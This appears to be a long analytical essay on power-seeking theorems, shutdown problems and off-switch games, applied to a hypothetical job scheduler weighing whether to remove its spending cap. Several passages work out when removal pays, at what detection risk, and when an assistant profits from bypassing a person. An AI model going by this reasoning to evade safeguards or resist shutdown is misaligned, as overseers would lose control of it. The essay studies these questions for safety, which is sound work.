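The theorem depends on three definitions. A policy's *visit distribution* lists how often the policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the visits of an agent that stays in one state forever add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of these weighted visits times the state's reward. The set of visit distributions an agent can produce from a state therefore describes the agent's options there, whatever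 its goal.

One set *contains a copy* of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. After shutdown, the agent's only option is to stay shut down. If we swap the names of the shutdown state and a state in the right-hand room, staying shut down becomes staying in that room, which the agent can do if it goes right. The set of options after going right therefore contains a copy of the set after shutdown, along with other options.

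The third definition is of *most*. A reward function gives each state a number, and those numbers can be reassigned among the states in different ways. Going right beats shutting down for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments favour going right as favour shutting down. This allows a tie, so it is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". Turner and colleagues also show that the reverse claim is false when the larger set has a further option that is uniquely best for some reward function.

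Under the theorem, an action is optimal for most reward functions if the options after it contain a copy of the options after another action, and the agent has no other route to the states behind either action. The proof pairs reward functions. If a reward function favours shutting down over going right, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and its counterpart in the right-hand room produces one that favours going right, because going right now offers what shutting down offered before. Each reward function is paired with a different one, so at least as many favour going right as favour shutting down.

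A second theorem covers agents that maximise only their long-run average reward, which depends only on where they end up. For any given state, such as shutdown, most reward functions make it better to end up somewhere else. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better to avoid a nearby ghost, because an agent that survives can still reach thousands of endings.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the best reward per step that the agent can get from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Each state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

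The paper states that its results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that they do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Its lead author went further in a doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), taking the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" because most possible goals conflict with ours. Inferring "very probably" from a result about "most reward functions" assumes that the goals of real systems resemble a random draw from those functions.

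### Agents that make mistakes, and agents that people train

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the agent need not be optimal. It only needs to be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose Pac-Man can end in death, with a cherry or with an apple, and the agent values these at 10, 5 and 0, so it chooses death. Swapping death's value with either fruit's value gives a variant of the agent that survives, so the variants that survive outnumber the others by two to one. In general, if n such swaps exist and lead to different variants, the ratio is at least n to one.

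The agent must be retargetable between outcomes, because retargetability between actions can have the opposite effect. Turner and Tadepalli give an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player begins with five actions. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down a ladder. Under most settings, a rule that values the actions directly will choose one of the other four, and the player will die.

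The agent must also be able to find the outcomes. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never leaves the game's first room, so changing its reward cannot redirect it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and to seek power more often as a result.

Turner and colleagues also describe a junction where going left leads to two end states and going right leads to three. However, two of the three on the right can each be reached only by one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will probably find only the other three end states. If each end state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of those three has an average reward of 3/4, compared with 5/6 for the best of all five. Going right offers more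 options in principle, but this agent has more to gain by going left, where it knows of two end states instead of one. Similarly, removing a safeguard doesn't help a search that will never generate the plans that removal makes possible.

Training also shapes an agent's goals, so they are not drawn at random from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore considered only the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour in training. There are usually several. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

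Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states that the agent never visited, so we can permute those rewards and still have a reward function compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar put the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down, and assumed that it had learned one of the compatible reward functions at random. Let n be the number of states that the agent can reach and revisit often enough, after discounting, to count for more than one visit. Then at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, which is 83% when n is 5 and 99% when n is 99.

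This result relies on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list and hope that others will relax. In their model, shutdown gives its reward once, other states can give theirs repeatedly, and no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because an agent that lost a little reward at every step might do better to shut down. The agent must also be unable to return to any state it visited in training. The result does not cover a safeguard that the agent met throughout its training, because training will already have constrained some of the rewards involved.

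### The safeguard as part of the environment

Off switches fit these theorems well because an agent that is off has only one option. Most safeguards leave an agent with several options, but the theorems can cover them too if the state of the world includes whether the safeguard is on and the agent has an action that turns the safeguard off. For example, an agent might be able to reach two end states with the safeguard on and five with it off.

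If removal is free, keeps both of the old end states and adds three new ones, we don't need to permute anything. Let A be the set of end states that the agent can reach with the safeguard on, and B the set it can reach with the safeguard off. Since A is part of B,

max u(s) over B ≥ max u(s) over A

for every reward function u. In words, the best of five can't be worse than the best of two of them. This is true of one agent with one known goal, whereas Turner's theorem only compares numbers of goals.

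Removing the restriction is strictly better only if the best of the five end states is one of the three new ones. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of this is 3/5. The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so removing the restriction raises the average best reward from 2/3 to 5/6.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) extends the argument to actions with uncertain results. Each option is then a lottery that gives every possible outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that a second does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range of lotteries in every direction, as a large sum of money roughly does, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it and will take at least a small risk to get it.

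The figures change if the agent's reward may depend on the safeguard itself. "Job finished with the cap on" and "job finished with the cap off" are then separate states with separate rewards, so the five end states available without the cap are all different from the two available with it. The best of the seven is among the five with probability 5/7, so removing the cap now makes the agent worse off with probability 2/7. The average gain is still 1/6. Turner's theorem covers this case, because a set of five end states contains a copy of a set of two. Turner and Tadepalli's bound rounds the ratio of 5 to 2 down and guarantees odds of at least two to one. The job scheduler is a simpler case, because its score does not depend on whether the cap is on.

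Both calculations treat the choice as final. An agent that can remove the safeguard later keeps nearly all its options by waiting, and loses only what it would have gained in the meantime. Turner and colleagues suggest that final choices are fairly common where actions are irreversible. An agent whose operator is about to switch it off faces a final choice, but an agent with a daily spending cap may not.

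A high chance that removal helps does not imply a large gain:

| End states with the safeguard | End states without it | Chance that removal is strictly better | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 0.167 |
| 2 | 50 | 96% | 0.314 |
| 20 | 50 | 60% | 0.028 |
| 200 | 500 | 60% | 0.003 |

The chance that an agent gains by removing a safeguard depends on the ratio between the number of end states it can reach with the safeguard and the number it can reach without it. The size of the gain depends mostly on how few end states the safeguard allows. An agent that can choose among 200 end states can probably find one worth almost as much as the best of 500. An agent therefore has less to gain from removing a safeguard that leaves it plenty of good options, even if that safeguard rules out more outcomes than one that leaves few.

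In the original example, if an agent must decide before it learns what the end states are worth, removing the safeguard is a loss on average when the cost is above 1/6. An agent that already knows their worth will remove the safeguard whenever the best new end state beats the best old one by more than the cost. This happens for 38% of reward functions at a cost of 1/6 and about 10% at a cost of 1/2.

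Even a tiny amount of extra time or effort can reverse what most goals favour. In an example in the appendix of Turner and colleagues' paper, a longer route leads to a place from which the agent can reach three end states, and a shorter route leads to two of the three. The place on the longer route has more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But for two-thirds of reward functions, the shorter route leads to the best of the three end states, so the longer route only adds delay. Similarly, if a safeguard rules out one end state in three and takes any effort to remove, most goals favour leaving it in place.

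### When removal takes something away

The inclusion argument requires that every outcome the agent could reach with the safeguard is still reachable without it. But removing the safeguard may destroy an outcome. For example, customers may value a schedule with a manager's approval more than the same schedule without it, and an agent that removes the approval step can no longer produce an approved schedule. Suppose removal destroys one of the two old end states and still adds three. The agent is then worse off whenever the lost end state was the best of the five, which has a probability of 1/5, and the average gain falls from 1/6 to 2/15.

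People may also react to the removal. Suppose the company notices it with probability r and shuts the agent down, leaving it with a single end state worth 1/2 on average. Removal is then worth 5/6 − r/3 on average. If r is above 1/2, this is less than the 2/3 available with the safeguard on. Turner's theorem does not apply here, because every option after removal now includes a chance of shutdown and so cannot be a copy of an option without that chance. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to meet.

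A safeguard can be useful to the agent as a commitment. Another team might lend the scheduler spare machines only because the cap stops it from taking too many. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives a more extreme case in a draft on instrumental convergence. An agent that wants only paperclips will soon have the option of giving one up. A predictor who is never wrong has already given it 100 paperclips if and only if he predicted that it would give one up. If the agent learns the prediction before choosing, it does better to keep its paperclip whatever the prediction was. The predictor foresaw this, so he gave the agent nothing.

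An agent that had bound itself to hand over the paperclip would have ended up with 99. In Gallow's version, an agent that can't bind itself will give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. A restriction that forced the agent to hand over the paperclip would therefore remove an option and leave it 99 paperclips better off. The inclusion argument fails in such cases because it assumes that each option leads to the same result whatever other options the agent has.

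The score may also depend on whether the safeguard is removed. In the example with two and five end states, if designers deduct 1/2 from the score for removal, about 10% of reward functions still favour removal, and if they deduct 1, none do. Tarsney considers agents with an aversion to seeking power, which could stop them from seeking it even when more power would serve their other goals. He thinks the overall tendency might survive if we know nothing about an agent's values, because an attraction to power is then as likely as an aversion, but designers who wrote the score do know something about what it favours.

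### What counting goals says about an actual agent

Turner's theorem depends on the number of states, which designers can change. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of what either room offers. The theorem's reasoning then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland over going left or right.

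Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem must then either accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, or say that a sophisticated agent would see that its states are all much alike and value Dreamland about as much as a single shutdown state. The first answer would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. If defenders give the second, they can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states, yet the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown depended on that number.

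The second answer seems to me to describe most real scores correctly. It also undermines the figures of 3/5 and 5/7, which depend on how finely we divide outcomes into end states, but it doesn't affect the inclusion argument. Suppose designers add ten harmless end states that the agent can reach with the safeguard on. If the end states reachable with and without the safeguard are all separate, the chance that removal is best falls from 5/7 to 5/17. If removal keeps the ten new states and the original two within reach, it still can't leave the agent worse off, however we count end states.

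Thorstad's other formal objection is that permutations are little help in predicting how a given agent will behave. Suppose an agent at the junction values shutdown at 3, the two further states on the left at 2 each and the two on the right at 1 each. It will shut itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the states on the right, the agent will go right instead. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the swap matters only if it could easily have had the swapped values.

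Thorstad doubts that giving an agent more harmful options makes it more likely to choose one. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her was not close to having the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the things that person could do means that far more permutations of their preferences favour a crime, but it does not make them more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects the same of an intelligent agent with reasonably good training. Thorstad also distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it.

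Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They note that designers try to specify good reward functions, so some permutations are likelier than others, but add that it may be hard to find ones that do not reward harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar go further towards an answer by restricting the goals to those that fit the training. However, they still draw at random from the goals that remain, so Thorstad's objection still applies. We don't need to settle this for a system with a known score, such as the scheduler, because we can look at its jobs to find out whether it would gain from a higher cap.

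In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, but still finds only weak tendencies. In a single decision, the agent is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. This differs from the inclusion argument because Gallow lets the agent care about every difference between outcomes, including how it brought them about. When the agent has more options or makes a sequence of choices, it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires and towards acts that give it more choices later.

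Five of the agent's seven complete plans begin by removing the safeguard. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, the bias towards later choices again gives a 5/7 probability of removal. The bias against chance may favour keeping the safeguard, since an agent that removes one often can't tell how people will respond. Neither bias guarantees a particular choice. The earlier draft proves that an agent with three possible acts will choose any given one with a probability of at least 25%. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

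Gallow also objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then calling it useful is a tautology, as it would be for free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that the inclusion results are elementary but still informative, because they imply that an agent may accept costs or risks to gain more options. Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely, if ever, meet the conditions exactly, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

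Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes is certain to get one of them in the first position and has a 92% chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has an 11% chance of getting it in the first position and a 25% chance in the second. Which position offers more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

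Removing a safeguard can involve the same kind of trade-off. An approval step may protect an agent from its worst mistakes but also keep it from its best results. Whether the agent would score higher without the step depends on which effect is larger, and we can't determine that by counting options.

An agent becomes easier to predict as it gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goal, an agent that maximizes expected utility can do no better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Many agents would accept large losses or risks to get it unless their prospects were already good. Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less where many powerful agents compete and none can hope for such control. The theory is therefore of little use for predicting whether a scheduler would remove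 one spending cap, but more useful for predicting whether a highly capable system would remove the last means of controlling it.

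## Which goals and time horizons make removal worthwhile

Whether an agent would gain by removing a safeguard depends on what its score rewards and how far into the future outcomes count toward it. Some scores give the agent a reason to keep the safeguard in working order.

### An open-ended goal and its break-even horizon

The argument applies most directly to an open-ended goal about outcomes, such as earning as much net value as possible. The job scheduler earns 64 on a busy day under its cap and would earn 100 without it. Suppose it could remove the cap permanently, but the work would take three days, during which it would run no jobs. Over T busy days, the scheduler earns 64T if it complies and 100(T − 3) if it removes the cap. Removal pays if

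100(T − 3) > 64T,

which means T > 8.3 days. A scheduler that scores each day separately would never start. One that scores a whole month would come out 780 ahead.

Some agents have no end date but value later rewards less. Suppose tomorrow's income counts γ times as much as today's. Removing the cap raises each day's income from 64 to 100 but delays all of it by three days, so removal is worthwhile if 100γ³ > 64, or γ > 0.86. At γ = 0.86, income a week away counts for only about a third as much as today's, so even a rather short-sighted agent can gain from removing the cap.

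A short horizon gives less protection against quick ways of removing a safeguard. In this example, the scheduler breaks even after about 2.8 times as long as it takes to remove the cap, so if removal took an hour, it would recover the lost output in under three hours.

The risk of getting caught makes removal less worthwhile. Suppose that with probability p the company catches the scheduler at the outset and stops it for good, so that it earns nothing. Over 30 days, removal is then worth 2,700(1 − p) on average, compared with 1,920 for compliance, so compliance is better if p exceeds 29%.

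| Horizon (days) | Earnings under the cap | Earnings after an undetected removal | Removal pays if the chance of getting caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 448 | 400 | never pays |
| 10 | 640 | 700 | 9% |
| 30 | 1,920 | 2,700 | 29% |
| 100 | 6,400 | 9,700 | 34% |
| 365 | 23,360 | 36,200 | 35% |

The last column never rises above 36%, however long the horizon. Over a very long period the three lost days hardly matter, so the agent is in effect comparing 100(1 − p) a day with 64, and the two are equal when p is 36%.

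A longer horizon can even favour compliance if the risk of being caught continues after the removal. Suppose the scheduler escapes notice at first, but at the end of each later day the company has a 1% chance of catching it and stopping it for good. Removal then earns more than compliance over any period from 9 days to about three months. Over 100 days it earns about 6,230 on average, less than the 6,400 from compliance, because the company will probably have caught the scheduler before the end. A longer horizon therefore raises both what an agent can gain from a removal that stays hidden and what it can lose from one that is eventually discovered.

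Discounting also affects the theorems on shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar count only states worth more than a single visit after discounting. If an agent needs ten extra steps to reach a state and then stays there forever, the state counts for γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) visits, where γ is now the discount factor per step. This is more than one only if γ is above about 0.84. With heavier discounting, distant states drop out of the count, and the theorem gives less reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues' broadest claim, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture about discount factors close to 1.

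### Tasks that the agent can finish

Suppose the company instead asks the scheduler on Monday morning to finish 60 machine-hours of jobs by Friday evening. The cap allows 80 hours over the five days. If the score counts only whether the jobs are finished, the scheduler gains nothing by removing the cap. If the company asked for 90 hours of jobs, the scheduler couldn't finish them under the cap, and removing it might be the only way to succeed.

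An off switch is harder to make irrelevant, because someone could press it before the work is done. Staying on through Wednesday helps the scheduler finish its jobs, but it no longer serves that purpose once the jobs are finished.

A finite task also becomes more like an open-ended one if the agent maximizes its probability of success. Machines break down, so the scheduler might have a 98% chance of finishing under the cap and a 99.5% chance without it, so the cap again lowers its best attainable score slightly. If getting caught means failing the task, removing the cap is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 1.5%, far less than the 29% chance the open-ended scheduler would accept over 30 days.

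Designers could reduce the incentive further by setting the search to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. A plan that removes the cap would still pass, so the search might return one if it came up first. But the search would no longer rank that plan above an ordinary schedule that also passes.

### Rules, consent and the gap between useful and pursued

The scheduler's score has so far counted only its work, but an agent may care about several things at once. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis combines the claim that some means would help with many goals with the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those means. Thorstad has many goals that money would serve, but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

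In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) similarly argues that we can't predict whether an agent will resist being switched off without knowing all its goals and their weights, because staying on may serve one goal and conflict with others. Thorstad accepts that an agent may want to stay on if it thinks it can do better that way, but argues that a request to stop can change this preference. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to.

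According to a theorem in the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), as Thorstad sets it out, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to stop anyone from pressing it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. An agent that gives weight to people's consent violates this assumption, because it prefers a history in which it respected a request to an otherwise identical one in which it didn't.

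The best reply to Thorstad is that scruples must hold against large gains and against options that nobody foresaw. A scruple therefore has to grow at least as fast as what the agent can gain by ignoring it. In the scheduler's case, an undetected removal gains 36T − 300 over T days. A single deduction of 500 for removing the cap outweighs the gain of 420 over 20 days, but not the gain of 780 over 30 days. A deduction for each day without the cap works better, because at more than 36 a day, removal loses money over any horizon.

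Making the rule absolute, so that no gain can outweigh it, removes this problem, but almost any schedule has a tiny chance of exceeding the cap by accident. An agent that refused every such risk could do almost nothing, so its designers would have to decide how much risk to allow and would still have to define what counts as breaking the rule.

The problem of the nearest unblocked strategy returns when an agent has options that nobody foresaw. Consent is especially hard to define, since an agent can obtain it by manipulation. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of an agent that avoids being switched off early, which counts as resisting shutdown if it manipulates its user but not if it does good work. An agent can apply this distinction only if it has learned a great deal about what people want. Thornley fears that training may reward the wrong behaviour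 or teach the wrong lesson, and that developers have no reliable way to check which lesson an agent has learned.

Thorstad is more optimistic about what agents learn. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because the situation is new. Training on a wide range of situations teaches an agent what theft is, and Thorstad expects agents to learn about shutdown requests in the same way. To show that models understand such limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about a system that searches through thousands of plans, most of which nobody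 will read.

The reply to Thorstad is also incomplete, because it sets a standard for scruples without showing that trained agents fail to meet it. Thorstad points out that an agent which slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, because its goals differ from those people would want it to have, but that this gives it no reason to seize power. It would have a reason only if it cared far too little about the harm, or if its other goals became valuable enough to outweigh its concern. Imperfect training doesn't imply either condition. Even a fairly weak scruple could be enough to stop an agent from removing a modest safeguard such as the scheduler's cap.

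### Goals the agent is unsure of

In the cases so far, the agent complies because removal gains it nothing or because something it values outweighs the gain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that keeps a safeguard because it is useful. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act before the person can stop it, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

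Let U be the action's value to the person, which the person knows and the robot doesn't, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's uncertainty. If the person allows the action only when it is good for them, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as acting at once or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for the person.

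*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding the bookings she would reject.

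The first of the four conditions for circumvention fails here. Alice's power to refuse raises the best score Rob can expect, so Rob would lose by removing it. This is true even if Rob is fairly confident that the booking is good. For example, if the booking's value lies between −10 and 90, asking Alice has an expected value of 40.5, while booking outright has an expected value of 40.

The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person switching the robot off with a bolt of lightning doing so. If a stop is unrelated to whether the action is good, waiting is never better than the robot's best alternative. The scheduler's counting program is much more like the lightning than like Alice, because it stops jobs at 16 hours whatever the next job is worth. The scheduler may be able to infer something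 about what the company wants from its choice of 16 hours, but it learns nothing new from each stop. The off-switch game is therefore a better argument for approval steps and off switches than for automatic caps.

Mistakes by the person can also reverse the result. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever her true preference. When Rob is fairly confident, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so booking without asking is better once ε exceeds about 1.2%. In the first example, where Rob is much less sure, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and remains better until ε reaches about 31%. Rob therefore has more reason to tolerate Alice's mistakes when he is less sure of her preference.

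Rob can also listen to Alice without obeying her. If ε is 2% and Rob hears a refusal, the booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, so he would book anyway if nothing prevented it. Ignoring her may be reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs are accurate. But as Neth points out, this approach was supposed to help designers because they find it hard to specify a goal correctly, and specifying accurate initial beliefs about human preferences may be just as hard.

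Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow what is good for them. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is already clear and the toddler's decision would provide little information.

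As σ shrinks, so does the first term. An agent that learns what people want over months of work will therefore have less and less reason to wait for their approval, which weakens this protection over the long horizons where removing the safeguard benefits the agent most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent completely certain of its goal has reason to accept the switch only if the person never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person has limited powers of reasoning, the robot will keep its switch only if it is uncertain. But designers can't simply make an agent as uncertain as possible, because extra uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows faster when the agent has more actions to choose from.

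Waiting can also be the wrong choice when the agent knows something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code is for. Each combination is equally likely:

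| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the person does best by approving only on the new system, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks about new code but runs old code without asking, because old code helps on the old system and does little harm on the new one. The best joint plan therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though both players want the same thing and the person reasons perfectly.

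If the assistant could tell the person everything it had seen, it could always ask, and the problem would disappear. Partial remedies are less reliable. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. They also note that the original result assumes asking has no downside. When Rob is fairly confident, asking gains only 0.5, so a small delay would make Rob book without asking.

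Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another exception that matters for a broad search. An agent that can learn about its goal in other ways might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's proposal is meant for agents whose goals have turned out wrong and whose scruples developers can't rely on. Developers would train an agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's life, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent would choose at random between two trajectories of different lengths, however much better one of them was.

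Such preferences are *incomplete*, which is different from being indifferent. Someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be unable to choose when the mint has chocolate chips added, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they were indifferent, any improvement to the mint would make them choose it. Similarly, an agent of Thornley's kind would not prefer a longer life, however much more it could achieve in one.

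In practice, an agent can rarely choose its lifespan outright, and its actions only change the odds. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that values nothing but paperclips:

| | Shut down early | Shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

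An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each time shutdown could come. Allowing it gives one more paperclip in either case, so the agent allows it. Thornley's proof also assumes that the agent won't sacrifice anything merely to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Such an agent never resists shutdown if resisting would leave it worse off for every possible time of shutdown. Thornley thinks this condition nearly always holds, because resisting takes time or resources that the agent could have used to pursue its goal.

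The proposal protects the off switch but not other safeguards. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 later if nobody shuts it down before then. Early shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works, so working earns $100 on average and stealing only $3. The agent still steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early.

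For the scheduler, this would eliminate the deterrent in the break-even calculation. Suppose the company will either shut the scheduler down after one day or let it run for 30, and training has made the scheduler weight the two cases equally. Removing the cap earns 0 in the first case and 2,700 in the second, while complying earns 64 and 1,920. The scheduler would remove the cap even if doing so made early shutdown 90% likely, whereas an ordinary maximizer would comply once that risk passed 29%.

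Thornley accepts that such agents can be reckless, and replies that people can shut them down and retrain them to care about the rules they broke. It may be simpler for the company to punish removal by blocking the scheduler's jobs for a month without sending the shutdown signal. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, and shows that these agents will still take care to avoid other kinds of incapacity, such as being hit by a car, so the threat would deter the scheduler as it would an ordinary agent.

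Another weakness is that the agent may arrange in advance for something else to resist shutdown on its behalf. Thornley describes an agent that will soon learn whether a long life would be profitable. It can build a robot now that will prevent early shutdown only if a long life would be profitable. This raises the share of long lives that are profitable from 17% to 44%, so the agent builds the robot if doing so takes few enough resources. Thornley expects this to be rare because such arrangements use up resources and require the agent to commit itself or the robot to a later course of action.

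Thorstad objects that the proposal sacrifices too much performance, because there are often good reasons to prefer a longer life. *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026), by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others, tested the training method on agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed. But they would choose the short game just as often if the long one offered a thousand times as many coins. Whether the lost performance is acceptable depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist, and Thorstad and Thornley disagree about that likelihood.

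### Which assumptions the argument needs

| Assumption | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard lowers the best score attainable within the agent's horizon | Needed | An agent with hours to spare gains nothing from a higher cap |
| The search generates a way round that still pays after costs and risks | Needed | Over 30 days, a 29% chance of being stopped at the outset cancels the gain |
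| The horizon is longer than the break-even point | Needed | This is 8.3 days if removal takes three days, and under three hours if it takes one hour |
| The score gives rules and consent too little weight to outweigh the gain | Needed | A deduction of more than 36 a day makes removing the cap a loss |
| The agent prefers some running times to others | Needed for off switches only | Thornley's agents may still remove a cap |
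| The goal is open-ended | Strengthens the argument | A finite task can also give a reason for removal, but usually a weaker one |
| The agent is certain of its goal | Strengthens the argument | An uncertain agent may still bypass people who make mistakes or know less than it does |
| Most possible goals favour removal | Can be dropped | It matters only when nobody knows what the agent's score rewards |
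| The agent values power or survival for its own sake | Can be dropped | A higher score is reason enough |

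## How common and how many steps deep such plans are

The example with two kinds of plan assumed that one candidate in 10,000 gets around the safeguard, but the real share could be one in ten or one in a trillion. Some AI safety researchers believe that for very hard goals, most of the plans that work are dangerous. Others answer that nobody can state such a share without specifying how the plans are generated.

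### A random plan for a very hard goal

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger asked readers to imagine drawing a random plan, weighted by length, from all the plans that anyone could write in an existing formal language. They know only that the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability, such as whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain as software). Bensinger claimed that carrying out this plan would almost certainly kill everyone.

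Bensinger gave three reasons. Succeeding at such a hard task usually takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats along the way. People are both resources and threats, because their bodies, food and air are usable material and they might build a rival AI. By the same reasoning, a person with an off switch is a threat to the plan, so most of these plans would also circumvent safeguards. Bensinger accepted that there are exceptions but thought the vast majority of successful plans were like this, and concluded that the danger is "in the task itself".

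If shorter plans are more likely to be drawn, it isn't obvious that dangerous plans are more likely than safe ones. Suppose each extra bit of text halves a plan's chance of being drawn. Adding a particular 100-bit set of instructions for removing threats then makes a plan about 10³⁰ times less likely. But the shortest text that works might be an instruction to build a powerful optimizer and let it find the steps, which could be very dangerous. Bensinger didn't calculate which effect is larger.

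### Turner's reply

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner (2026) replied to Bensinger and Zack M. Davis, who had called instrumental convergence a fact about the space of possible plans and not about AI psychology. Turner defines "AI psychology" broadly, as anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search algorithm. Turner doesn't argue that powerful AI would be safe.

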